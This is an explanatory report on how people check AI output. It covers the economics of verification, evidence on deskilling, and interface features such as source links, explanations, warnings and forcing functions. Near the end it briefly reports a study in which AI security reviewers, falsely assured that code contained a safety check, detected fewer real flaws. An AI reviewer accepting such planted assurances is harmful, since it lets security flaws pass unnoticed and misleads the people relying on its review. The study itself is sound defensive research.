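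The average loss from an error can be £2,000 even when a few orders have far more at stake. For example, an error might cost £1,000 on 990 orders and £101,000 on the other ten. With the new model, a check is worth £3 on an ordinary order and £303 on a large one, so the company should still check the ten large orders, at a total cost of £200. If it drops all checks, the decision will probably look wise at first, because there is about a 95% chance that none of those ten orders contains an error.

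*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) develops a more detailed version of this rule, in which workers also choose how long to check. Each extra minute of checking is less likely to reveal an error than the one before. A sensible worker stops when the chance that an error remains is too small to justify another minute. That threshold depends on the costs, not on how often the tool makes errors.

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. The worker should stop checking once the chance of a remaining error falls to about 0.85%. That takes about 12 minutes with a tool that is wrong 10% of the time and about four with one that is wrong 2% of the time. Either way, 0.85% of finished work contains an error, so the better tool makes the work faster but not more accurate. Accuracy improves only when the tool's error rate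 falls below 0.85%, at which point the worker stops checking. This exact result depends on Lijo's assumptions about how quickly people find errors, and under other assumptions the share of work with errors would vary.

A worker also has to judge the tool's error rate correctly. If a tool is wrong more than 8.5% of the time in this example and the worker thinks it errs a tenth as often as it does, she saves about 12 minutes per task, but the extra errors later take up so much time that the overall result is a loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes, so checking somewhat too much wastes less time than checking far too little. Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers but not on people. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also argues, from theory, that whether a better model improves the joint result depends partly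 on workers' misjudgement of AI.

Few employees know how often their tool makes errors on a particular kind of task. In the furniture example, the £20 check costs more than it saves when the error rate is below about 1.7%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the company would have to check about 180 drafts in a row, thoroughly enough to catch any error, and find none. An employee who has stopped checking gathers no such evidence, and may not notice if the tool gets worse or if she has begun to give it harder work.

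### When someone else bears the loss

The rule gives a different answer when an employee spends her own time checking but others bear most of the loss. Suppose the old model gets 5% of orders wrong, but only a tenth of each £2,000 loss affects the employee, perhaps through extra work or damage to her reputation. The check is still worth £60 to everyone affected, but only £6 to her. If she values the effort of checking at £20, it makes sense for her to skip it. She would have to bear at least a third of the loss for the check to be worth her effort.

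A sales representative in the survey by Lee and colleagues described a similar position. The representative had to meet a daily quota or risk being fired, so used AI to save time and had little time to think about the output. Checking took time away from meeting that day's quota, while a customer might discover an error weeks later.

Another respondent, who used ChatGPT to write marketing campaigns, said that another part of the team handled verification. This can be a good reason not to check. If colleagues do verify the text, an error she misses does little harm, and a second check may be a waste of time. Relying on them becomes a problem if they assume she has already checked it.

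Rejecting an answer can also create work. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they marked an AI figure as wrong. These participants marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more errors, but their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. The extra work seems to have made them less willing to reject the AI's figures, right or wrong.

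The best evidence that people make less effort when AI is better dates from 2022 and doesn't involve generative AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. He gave some of them AI recommendations of varying quality and told them how good the AI was. Compared with recruiters who had worse AI, those with better AI spent less time on the applications, were more likely to simply choose the candidate it recommended, and made less accurate assessments. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

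Dell'Acqua also attributes the failure to check to the effort it takes. In his mathematical model, a recruiter can either make the effort to reach the right decision or follow the AI. As the AI improves, following it becomes more attractive, even when the recruiter would have caught its mistakes. The saved effort can be worth more to her than the lost accuracy, but the employer gets only the decisions and can be worse off.

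Tying pay to accuracy becomes a more expensive way to get employees to check AI output as the AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. When errors are rare, most checks find nothing, so an employee who skips them usually produces the same result as one who doesn't. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows mathematically that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of getting people to make any effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

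Suppose that at the furniture company, a check takes effort that an employee values at £20 and catches 60% of errors. With the old model, the check changes the outcome of 3% of orders, so it is worth her while only if she earns at least £667 more for a correct order than for a wrong one (£20 ÷ 0.03). With the new model, it changes only 0.3% of outcomes, so she would have to earn at least £6,667 more, which is over three times the £2,000 loss that the company wants to prevent.

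Pay has had mixed effects in experiments. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they received pay and feedback together, but Beck and colleagues found no consistent effect from a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. Participants also had to understand the emissions rules to spot some of the errors, and a larger bonus would not have given them that knowledge.

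## Does regular reliance weaken the skills that checking needs?

Beginners who do a task with AI tend to learn less from it than beginners who do it themselves, which leaves them less prepared to check the AI's work. It is less clear whether experienced people lose their skills. One study of doctors found that their skills declined after AI was introduced, but two others did not. Nobody appears to have tested whether months of using generative AI make employees worse at finding errors in what it writes, so most of the evidence concerns related skills.

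### Three claims about skill

Suppose the furniture company starts using an AI tool to review supplier contracts. A purchasing manager who has read contracts for ten years may lose some of her skill because she no longer practises, which is called deskilling. A graduate who joins after the tool arrives may never learn to read a contract closely. Another colleague may still be able to read contracts as well as ever but no longer bother, because the tool is usually right.

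All three could miss a bad clause, but for different reasons. The manager needs practice, the graduate needs teaching, and the colleague needs time or a reason to check. If they began catching fewer errors, the company could not tell from that alone which problem it had.

To show that people lose a skill, researchers would have to test them without AI before they start using it and again after months of regular use, and compare them with similar people who never used it. Without that comparison, they might mistake the effect of some other change, such as harder contracts, for an effect of AI. To show that beginners fail to learn a skill, researchers would have to randomly assign them to learn with or without AI, then test everyone without it, preferably weeks later. To show that people have stopped using a skill they still have, researchers would have to find that people who miss an error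 when working with AI can spot it without AI or when told to look for one.

The best way to test checking would be to give people AI answers with known errors. Most studies instead test what people know about the subject or how well they do the task. Both matter, because people need to know the subject to recognise many errors. But a person can know a subject well and still approve a bad draft, as the doctors in Biro's experiment did.

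### Do experienced people lose skills?

The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling from AI, published by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. The study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI in the study marks suspected growths on the video and is not generative AI.

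The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. They compared the three months before four Polish centres introduced the tool with the three months after, when the doctors were using it for some patients but not others. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before the tool was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of six percentage points could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5.

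The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the tool. The two periods also involved different patients. If those in the second period had fewer adenomas, the rate would have fallen even if the doctors were as skilled as before. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Each period lasted three months, so the season may also have affected the rate.

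The study measured how well doctors find growths that nobody has pointed out to them. A reviewer needs a similar ability to notice a risky clause that an AI summary left out. But the researchers did not test whether doctors noticed when the AI was wrong.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found a different result. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found at least one growth of five millimetres or more. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after AI was removed. After adjustment for differences between patients, the final rate was not clearly better or worse than the initial rate. For the six experienced doctors,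 the rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, with no clear change at any point.

These results don't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, they are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. For the less experienced doctors, an average of about 17 months also passed between the first and last phases, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss. Like the Polish study, the trial had no group that never used AI.

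Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI held steady after the tool was introduced. Doctors who already found many adenomas learned faster. This study has the same problem, because doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years.

The timing of the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while the doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the drop in Poland may have been temporary. They point to an earlier study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI. If the Polish doctors had got into the habit of searching less, they may still have had the skill but not been using it fully.

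The Polish situation is closer to office work. Few employees give up their AI tool for months, but many use it every day and occasionally have to do something without it. For them, even a temporary drop in skill would matter, because it would last as long as they kept using the tool. But spotting a growth on a moving image is very different from reading a contract, and the colonoscopy studies can't show whether or how quickly skill at reading contracts fades.

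### Do beginners learn less?

The evidence on beginners is stronger because researchers can randomly choose who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. All had instructions and web search, and half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write a complete solution to both tasks. They had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

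People who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15% of the available points (Shen and Tamkin give 17%). They were not clearly faster, but all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not. Shen did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Anthropic sells AI tools for programmers, so the result does not suit its commercial interests.

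This study comes closer than the others to measuring error detection. The gap between the groups was largest on the quiz's debugging questions, which tested finding and explaining faults in code, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. However, Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison. The faults were also in quiz questions, so the study doesn't show how many errors people would have caught in code an AI had just written for them.

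People without AI probably got better at debugging because they had to do more of it. They ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI. Some of the errors occur only when a programmer misunderstands how Trio works, so fixing them meant learning what the quiz later tested.

How much people learned with AI varied greatly with how they used it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people who had access to AI into six groups.

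| How people used the AI (Shen and Tamkin) | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
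| Began with a question or two and ended up delegating everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top half of the table averaged about 69%, which is close to what people without AI appear to have scored. The other 12 averaged about 33%. The people who repeatedly asked the AI to check the code learned the least and took the longest. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores.

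These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI. Curious or able programmers may both ask more questions and do better in quizzes. The table therefore doesn't show that an employer could protect learning by telling staff to ask for explanations.

The experiment also took only about an hour. Participants received a flat fee of $150 and had no reason to remember Trio afterwards, whereas someone who needed it for work might have tried harder to learn it. The study shows that people who used AI to get through an unfamiliar task knew less about it straight afterwards. It doesn't prove that AI makes people slower and dumber, a conclusion that some readers drew and that the engineer Sean Goedecke questions in *How does AI impact skill formation*. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of knowledge to be larger with AI agents, which can do a whole task with even less involvement from the user.

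Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. It took place at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes had four 90-minute maths sessions. Some practised with a GPT-4 tool much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a GPT-4 tutor the researchers instructed to protect learning, and some without AI.

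*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that during practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than pupils without AI, and those with the tutor did 127% better. When the researchers took the tools away, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. The tutor largely prevented this harm.

Pupils with the tutor had more than doubled their performance in practice, but without it they did only about as well as pupils who had never had AI, so their practice results were a very poor guide to how much they had learned. A trainee at work may likewise produce excellent work with AI while learning little, and a manager who judges her by that work could overestimate what she has learned.

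Bastani and colleagues' experiment tested whether pupils could solve maths problems, not whether they could find mistakes in an AI's solutions. A pupil who can't solve a type of problem will probably also struggle to see why a wrong solution is wrong.

In two studies closer to office work, the benefits of AI did not last once people worked without it. Shen and Tamkin describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which people used generative AI for tasks such as writing a performance review or a welcome email. Their work improved, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks that they did alone. In a study by Wiles and colleagues, consultants without a technical background could do data science with AI but not without it. As Shen and Tamkin describe them, these studies show that people failed to gain a lasting skill, not that their existing skills declined. The findings still matter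 for checking, because a consultant who can produce a statistical analysis only with AI is badly placed to notice when the analysis is wrong.

Research from 2026 has not settled how large these effects are. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a June working paper on maths students, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, whose title gives its conclusion, and cautions that a single study can't show how much AI harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments for which they could use AI than in supervised exams without it. The gap may reflect dependence on AI, but the paper does not attribute it to AI because exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes. The study also had too few students to tell whether results depended on how they used AI. No randomised study yet appears to have followed new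 employees for months, roughly the time it takes to learn a job.

### Skills that people keep but don't use

Short experiments provide the best evidence that people don't always use the skills they have. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people whose chatbot was wrong solved fewer puzzles than people without one. People were assigned to the two groups at random and wouldn't have forgotten how to add within one session, so some people with the chatbot must have been able to solve puzzles that they got wrong. Unlike the studies of learning, this experiment directly measured whether people corrected an AI's errors.

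Surveys also suggest that people sometimes use poor AI output for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. GoTo's *The Pulse of Work in 2026* (2026) found that 43% of employees had used AI output even though they suspected that it was poor or contained errors. Since they already had doubts, more subject knowledge alone would probably not have stopped them. People also report making less effort when they are confident in the AI, which could lead them to use poor output even if their skills are intact.

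A skill that people stop using may eventually fade. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The amazement is kind of wearing off a little bit* that 72% of managers and more senior staff surveyed at large American companies said their focus had shifted from creating outputs to managing what AI creates. They presumably get less practice at producing such work and more at reviewing it. It is unclear whether reviewing is enough to maintain the underlying skill.

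### What workers and managers believe

GoTo sells communications and IT software with AI features. Its survey, run with the research firm Workplace Intelligence between November 2025 and January 2026, covered 1,250 office workers and 1,250 IT decision-makers in ten countries. Of the employees, 39% said that relying on AI was eroding their skills and making them less intelligent, as did 46% of Generation Z. The question combines two claims, and someone who thinks their skills have declined may not think they have become less intelligent. Thirty percent said they felt unable to function without AI.

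The same survey found that 70% of employees had used AI for sensitive or high-stakes tasks when they knew they shouldn't, up from 54% a year earlier. For legal and compliance work, the share rose from 25% to 41%. These figures measure what employees use AI for, not what they can do without it, although people often quote them as evidence of growing dependence. Better tools would also tempt people to use AI for more kinds of work. The rise matters for checking because errors in legal work can be expensive and often take specialist knowledge to recognise.

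Managers are more optimistic, though many share the concern. *Accountable Acceleration* (Korst and Puntoni, 2025) reports a survey of about 800 decision-makers at American companies with more than 1,000 employees. GBK Collective, a marketing consultancy, ran the survey in June and July 2025, and the Wharton School sponsored it. Of the respondents, 89% agreed that generative AI enhances employees' skills in some tasks, and 43% agreed that it leads to declines in skill proficiency. At least 32% must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, because an employee can get better at analysing data with AI while getting worse at writing.

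Korst and Puntoni describe the 43% as leaders who see a risk of decline, but the question was about AI's current impact on the organisation. Among vice presidents and other senior leaders, 53% agreed, compared with 35% of managers and directors. Managers and directors probably see more of their staff's daily work, which is a reason to take the lower figure seriously. But they may mainly see finished work, which AI can improve even while skills decline.

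Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) reports that in Wharton and GBK's 2026 survey, 48% of senior leaders worried that their own skills or thinking were declining with AI, as did 46% of entry- and mid-level employees and 32% of managers and directors. These figures don't show whether concern has risen since 2025, because the earlier survey asked a different question and did not include ordinary employees.

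Such beliefs are weak evidence of how people's skills have changed. An employee who always works with AI rarely finds out what she can still do without it. But her beliefs may be partly accurate. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers without AI said they had learned more, and they did score higher on the quiz. Some of those with AI said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. None of the workplace surveys compared people's answers with a test, so they can't show whether the 39% in GoTo's survey are right about themselves.

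### Could the loss be harmless?

People have lost many skills without much harm. Accounting software took over most of the arithmetic that bookkeepers used to do, and accountants could spend the time on tax planning. Shen and Tamkin accept part of this argument. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because anyone can correct a small syntax mistake with an AI tool or a web search.

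A better tool also reduces the cost of losing the skill to check. In the furniture company's order system, a check that caught 60% of errors was worth £60 per order with the old model. If employees became less skilled and caught only 30%, the check would be worth £30, and the company would lose £30,000 for every 1,000 orders. With the new model, which gets 0.5% of orders wrong, ordinary orders aren't worth checking at either level of skill, so the company loses nothing on them. It still has to check the ten large orders, where an error costs £101,000. Halving the catch rate on these orders would cost the company about £1,500 in total.

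The argument is therefore right about most of the orders. But all of the remaining loss is on the orders with the most at stake, for which the company still needs a skilled reviewer. If staff no longer check ordinary orders, they also have fewer chances to become skilled reviewers.

People can also learn from AI. A trainee can ask it to explain a clause repeatedly without bothering anyone, and the programmers who asked Shen and Tamkin's assistant for explanations did well in the quiz. So far, the evidence that careful use avoids harm is stronger than the evidence that it builds skill. Bastani's tutor largely prevented the loss but did not clearly improve how pupils did on their own, and the less experienced Norwegian doctors found more growths while using AI but showed no clear lasting gain.

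Another objection is that checking calls for different skills from producing. If so, an employee could stop drafting contracts and still judge them well. Suppose an AI tool drafts an agreement with a chair supplier. The company must buy at least 2,000 chairs a month at €100 each. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, and the supplier can change its prices with 30 days' notice.

A purchasing manager who has never drafted a contract can find the problem here. If the supplier announces a 15% increase and the company gives notice the same day, it still has to pay the higher price for 60 days. On about 4,000 chairs at €15 extra each, that comes to €60,000. To see this, she has to read the three terms together and imagine what happens when prices rise, but she doesn't need to know how to word a clause.

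Other faults are harder for the manager to spot. Suppose the draft also limits the supplier's liability for late delivery to "direct losses". That sounds fair, but a lawyer would ask whether it covers profit lost when customers cancel orders. And if the draft has no clause on who pays to recall a faulty chair, nothing on the page would make her suspicious. Someone who has drafted many such agreements would probably notice the omission because she is used to writing that clause. Someone who has handled a recall might notice it too, even with no drafting experience, and so might a beginner with a good checklist.

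Checking therefore requires knowing what a piece of work has to achieve and how it can go wrong. People have traditionally learned much of this by producing such work themselves, although checking doesn't always require the ability to produce it. Shen and Tamkin's results fit this explanation. The programmers without AI had their largest advantage over the others in finding faults, and they had made and fixed more errors themselves. They might have learned as much by correcting someone else's faulty code, but the experiment didn't test that.

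A graduate might learn to check contracts by reviewing AI drafts if enough of the drafts contained faults and somebody told her which faults she had missed. An accurate tool makes this harder because it gives her few faults to learn from. If only one draft in 200 has a serious fault, a graduate who reviews two a week will see about one faulty draft every two years, and she may not notice it.

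## Which features of AI tools help people find errors?

Links to reliable sources help people reject wrong answers, although many people never open them. Explanations often make people accept more answers, both right and wrong, but they are more useful when they split the work into steps a reader can check quickly. There is little evidence on whether warnings help. The newest experiment on prompts that make people think before accepting an AI plan has contradictory results.

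### Source links and quoted passages

A link should make verification easier because the employee doesn't have to search for the evidence. The analyst whose AI tool credited a market figure to a trade association could open the link and look for the number. A quoted passage could save her more time by showing the sentence that supports the figure. But models can invent quotations, as the Delaware court case showed, so the software needs to copy the passage from the document instead of having the model write it.

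Many AI answers mention evidence without giving access to it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed about 369,000 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. In 31.9% of them, the chatbot appealed to research, reports, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The conversations took place between April 2023 and October 2025, and the saved records may lack some links that users saw. The gap may well be smaller in current tools that search the web.

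Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links and explanations in AI answers with 308 American adults in August 2024. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They saw an AI answer to each question, prepared with GPT-4o, and half of these answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

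| What came with the answer (Kim and colleagues) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Time on a right answer | Time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 63 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 65 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 74 seconds | 83 seconds |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 78 seconds | 86 seconds |

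Links alone reduced people's acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points without making them reject more of the right ones, but people took longer to respond. If an employee received 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and responded as these participants did, links would add about 22 minutes in total and lead her to reject one more wrong answer. She would also accept five or six more right answers, although this difference could be due to chance. Whether the extra time is worth it depends on how much harm an error would do.

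The questions were unusual because the researchers chose ones that most people in a pilot study got wrong, which probably explains why participants accepted wrong answers so readily and doubted so many right ones. The links were also better than many that employees get. Kim and colleagues found that all were real and relevant, whereas about a third of the Perplexity citations in the Haus Research audit were no use for checking answers.

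When answers included links, participants opened at least one in only 22% to 28% of cases. Those who did not open any may still have drawn conclusions from seeing them. Several said that sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had no sources. The presence of links is a poor test of accuracy, since a tool can attach them to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one.

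*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* is a 2025 study in which people asked their own questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased their trust in the answers, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random from earlier questions. People who checked the citations reported less trust, which may be because they already had doubts or because the citations disappointed them.

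Even people whose task is to judge accuracy often ignore references. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students used nine AI tools and judged the accuracy of the answers. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. The sample is too small for precise rates, and readers don't need to open all ten references that Claude attached to each answer. But most students were very satisfied with the answers, including those from tools with poor references.

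### Expressions of uncertainty

A tool that marks uncertain answers could help an employee choose which ones to check. Suppose ten of 100 answers are wrong, and the tool marks 15 as uncertain, including six of the wrong ones. By checking those 15 thoroughly, she can find six of the ten errors, but the other four remain among the 85 unmarked answers. If the tool had marked 15 answers at random, she would find one or two errors. If she rejects the marked answers instead of checking them, she loses nine right answers to avoid six wrong ones.

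An AI tool that expresses doubt helps people find errors only if it does so mainly when it is likely to be wrong, but a model's wording may not reflect its own signals of uncertainty.

Experiments suggest that people respond to how an AI tool words its uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, a 2024 experiment, Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges like the one in the title made people agree less often with an AI tool's answers to medical questions and get more of the questions right. The evidence from real conversations is weaker. Biswas and Lin found that users were slightly more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation, rather than dispute the answer, when the chatbot had expressed uncertainty. The researchers could see only what users typed next, so they couldn't tell whether anyone looked for evidence elsewhere.

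A smaller study by Kim and colleagues suggests that such questions achieve little. In June 2024, 16 people answered three questions each with ChatGPT, then tried again using follow-up requests, such as asking how confident it was or why its answer might be wrong. Across 47 repeated tasks, people corrected a wrong answer only three times, and in two of those cases ChatGPT had given a better answer the second time. Yet people became more confident in 19 of the 47 tasks and less confident in eight.

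### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

A model can usually produce an explanation for an answer whether or not the answer is right. To prepare their experiment, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer to each of 12 questions was correct. It supplied an explanation every time, and only three of the 12 explanations contradicted themselves. Participants then rated how well the AI justified its answers on a seven-point scale. Among answers with explanations but no links, right answers averaged 5.52 and wrong ones 5.51, so the explanations gave people almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

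Explanations made people more willing to accept the answers. An explanation without links raised the acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong ones by nearly five. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the links' benefit, raising the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 68.2% to 76.9%.

Researchers had seen this pattern before chatbots became common. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so each could have corrected the other's mistakes, but explanations did not help them do so.

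An explanation that increases over-reliance can still improve the overall result if the tool is accurate enough. Suppose people respond as they did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but the tool is right 90% of the time. They would answer 72% of questions correctly with an explanation, 69% with links, 74% with both and 63% with neither. They do slightly better with an explanation than with links because they reject fewer right answers. If they accepted every answer, they would be right 90% of the time. The example exaggerates the problem because people's own judgement on these questions was poor, but it shows how much rejecting right answers can reduce accuracy.

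A second line of research looks at how much effort checking takes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Checking a route drawn through a large maze is much quicker than finding one unaided, because a person only has to see whether the route crosses a wall. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) summarise the resulting view that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

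Suppose an AI tool tells the furniture company that a price rise of €15 per chair would cost it €90,000 before it could get out of the supply agreement, when the correct figure is €60,000. If the tool adds that its figure reflects the notice periods and the minimum order, the answer sounds well founded, but the purchasing manager would have to redo the calculation to check it. If the tool shows three months × 2,000 chairs × €15, she can see that it has charged the higher price for all three months of the notice period, although the new price applies only after the first month.

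These findings are compatible. Most of the explanations that Kim and colleagues tested gave facts that participants could check only by opening a link. The exceptions were explanations that contradicted themselves. In one, more than two-thirds of South Americans were said to live in Brazil, but the populations given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants were better at rejecting wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent.

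Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether a different layout makes reasoning easier to check. They gave 125 American undergraduates ten solutions to school maths problems and asked them whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong. One group read ordinary text, while the others saw the same reasoning in one of three interactive formats built with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These formats placed the problem and a summary of its key numbers beside the solution, and used the same colour for a quantity wherever it appeared.

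| Format (Zhou and colleagues) | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step found | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Lines of simplified program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram linking the steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats did better than ordinary text, with no clear difference among them. Students took no longer with these formats, and the small time savings may be due to chance.

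The first column of results is limited evidence that the new formats help people find errors. Nine of each student's ten solutions contained an error, so a student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. A format that only made students more suspicious would therefore also have raised their scores. The second column is better evidence, because students can't identify the wrong step through suspicion alone. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the new formats made students reject more correct answers.

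The formats also differed from ordinary text in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. The approach suits school maths well because every step follows from numbers on the screen, but a market analysis may depend on facts that no diagram of the reasoning can confirm.

### Warnings

Most AI tools carry a general notice that they can make mistakes. Most users already know this, and because the notice appears beside every answer, it does not help them decide which answers to doubt. In Skitka's flight experiment, students knew that the automated aid could be wrong and still followed most of its false directives.

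In a May 2025 survey by Kelley and colleagues, respondents read sample notices and longer explanations of AI, and highlighted the words they found helpful or unhelpful. They responded well to instructions such as "double-check for accuracy" and "verify results". They liked general statements that AI makes mistakes or can be inaccurate less, and particularly disliked text about inconsistent results. Some wanted more detail, including how often AI is wrong and how to check an answer quickly.

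Kelley and colleagues advise developers to avoid repeating vague warnings and to give practical tips for checking output, though they note that new users may need more reminders. Several of the researchers work for Google, which has to put such notices in its own products and has an interest in messages that don't deter customers.

The survey measured whether people liked the messages. Participants didn't have to find any errors, so the results don't show that the popular wording improves detection. An irritating message might make people check more than a pleasant one does. To find out, researchers would need to give groups the same AI answers, some of them wrong, with a different message for each group, and compare how many right and wrong answers each group rejected.

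A warning about a particular claim might help people find errors more than a general warning does. Liu and Gao tested this on AI models that review program code for security flaws, not on people. When the models were falsely assured that the code contained a safety check, the share of real flaws that some of them detected fell by up to 19 percentage points. Telling the models to be sceptical of such assurances did not reliably help. Having a model check each claim separately against the code, and then showing which claims had failed, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. A second model's gain was smaller and could have been due to chance. People may respond differently, but the result gives designers a reason to test specific warnings.

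### Cognitive forcing functions

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes users think before they accept an answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty decisions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). One such feature has people make their own decision before they see the AI's, so they can compare the two, but they must do part of the task themselves. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

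Asking employees to decide first is harder when the AI produces a long document, because they would have to write their own draft. Ghosh and colleagues therefore tested questions about the AI's plan, the list of steps that some tools show before or alongside the finished work. Their experiment, published in January 2026, involved 214 people in Britain and the United States and used plans and drafts from GPT-4o.

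Each participant reviewed five pieces of writing: a library notice, an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, reorganised council minutes and a news summary. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, went through the forcing function for their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers used the feedback to judge whether each person had recognised the error or correctly found none.

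| Group (Ghosh and colleagues) | People | What they did before the final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 60 | Clicked a button to proceed |
| Assumptions | 45 | Chose at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed |
| What if | 50 | Chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Answered the assumptions question, then the what-if question |

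Over-reliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and only these two groups clearly differed. No forcing function clearly reduced over-reliance compared with the control group's button, so the experiment only weakly supports the researchers' conclusion that the assumptions question reduced it. The assumptions group also rejected the fewest error-free drafts, but the groups did not clearly differ in under-reliance.

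The forcing functions did not clearly change how much effort people felt the work took overall, but people found the assumptions question alone less mentally demanding than the assumptions and what-if questions together. They rated the combination most helpful, although it did not clearly reduce over-reliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if question. One participant said the what-if question had interrupted their thinking.

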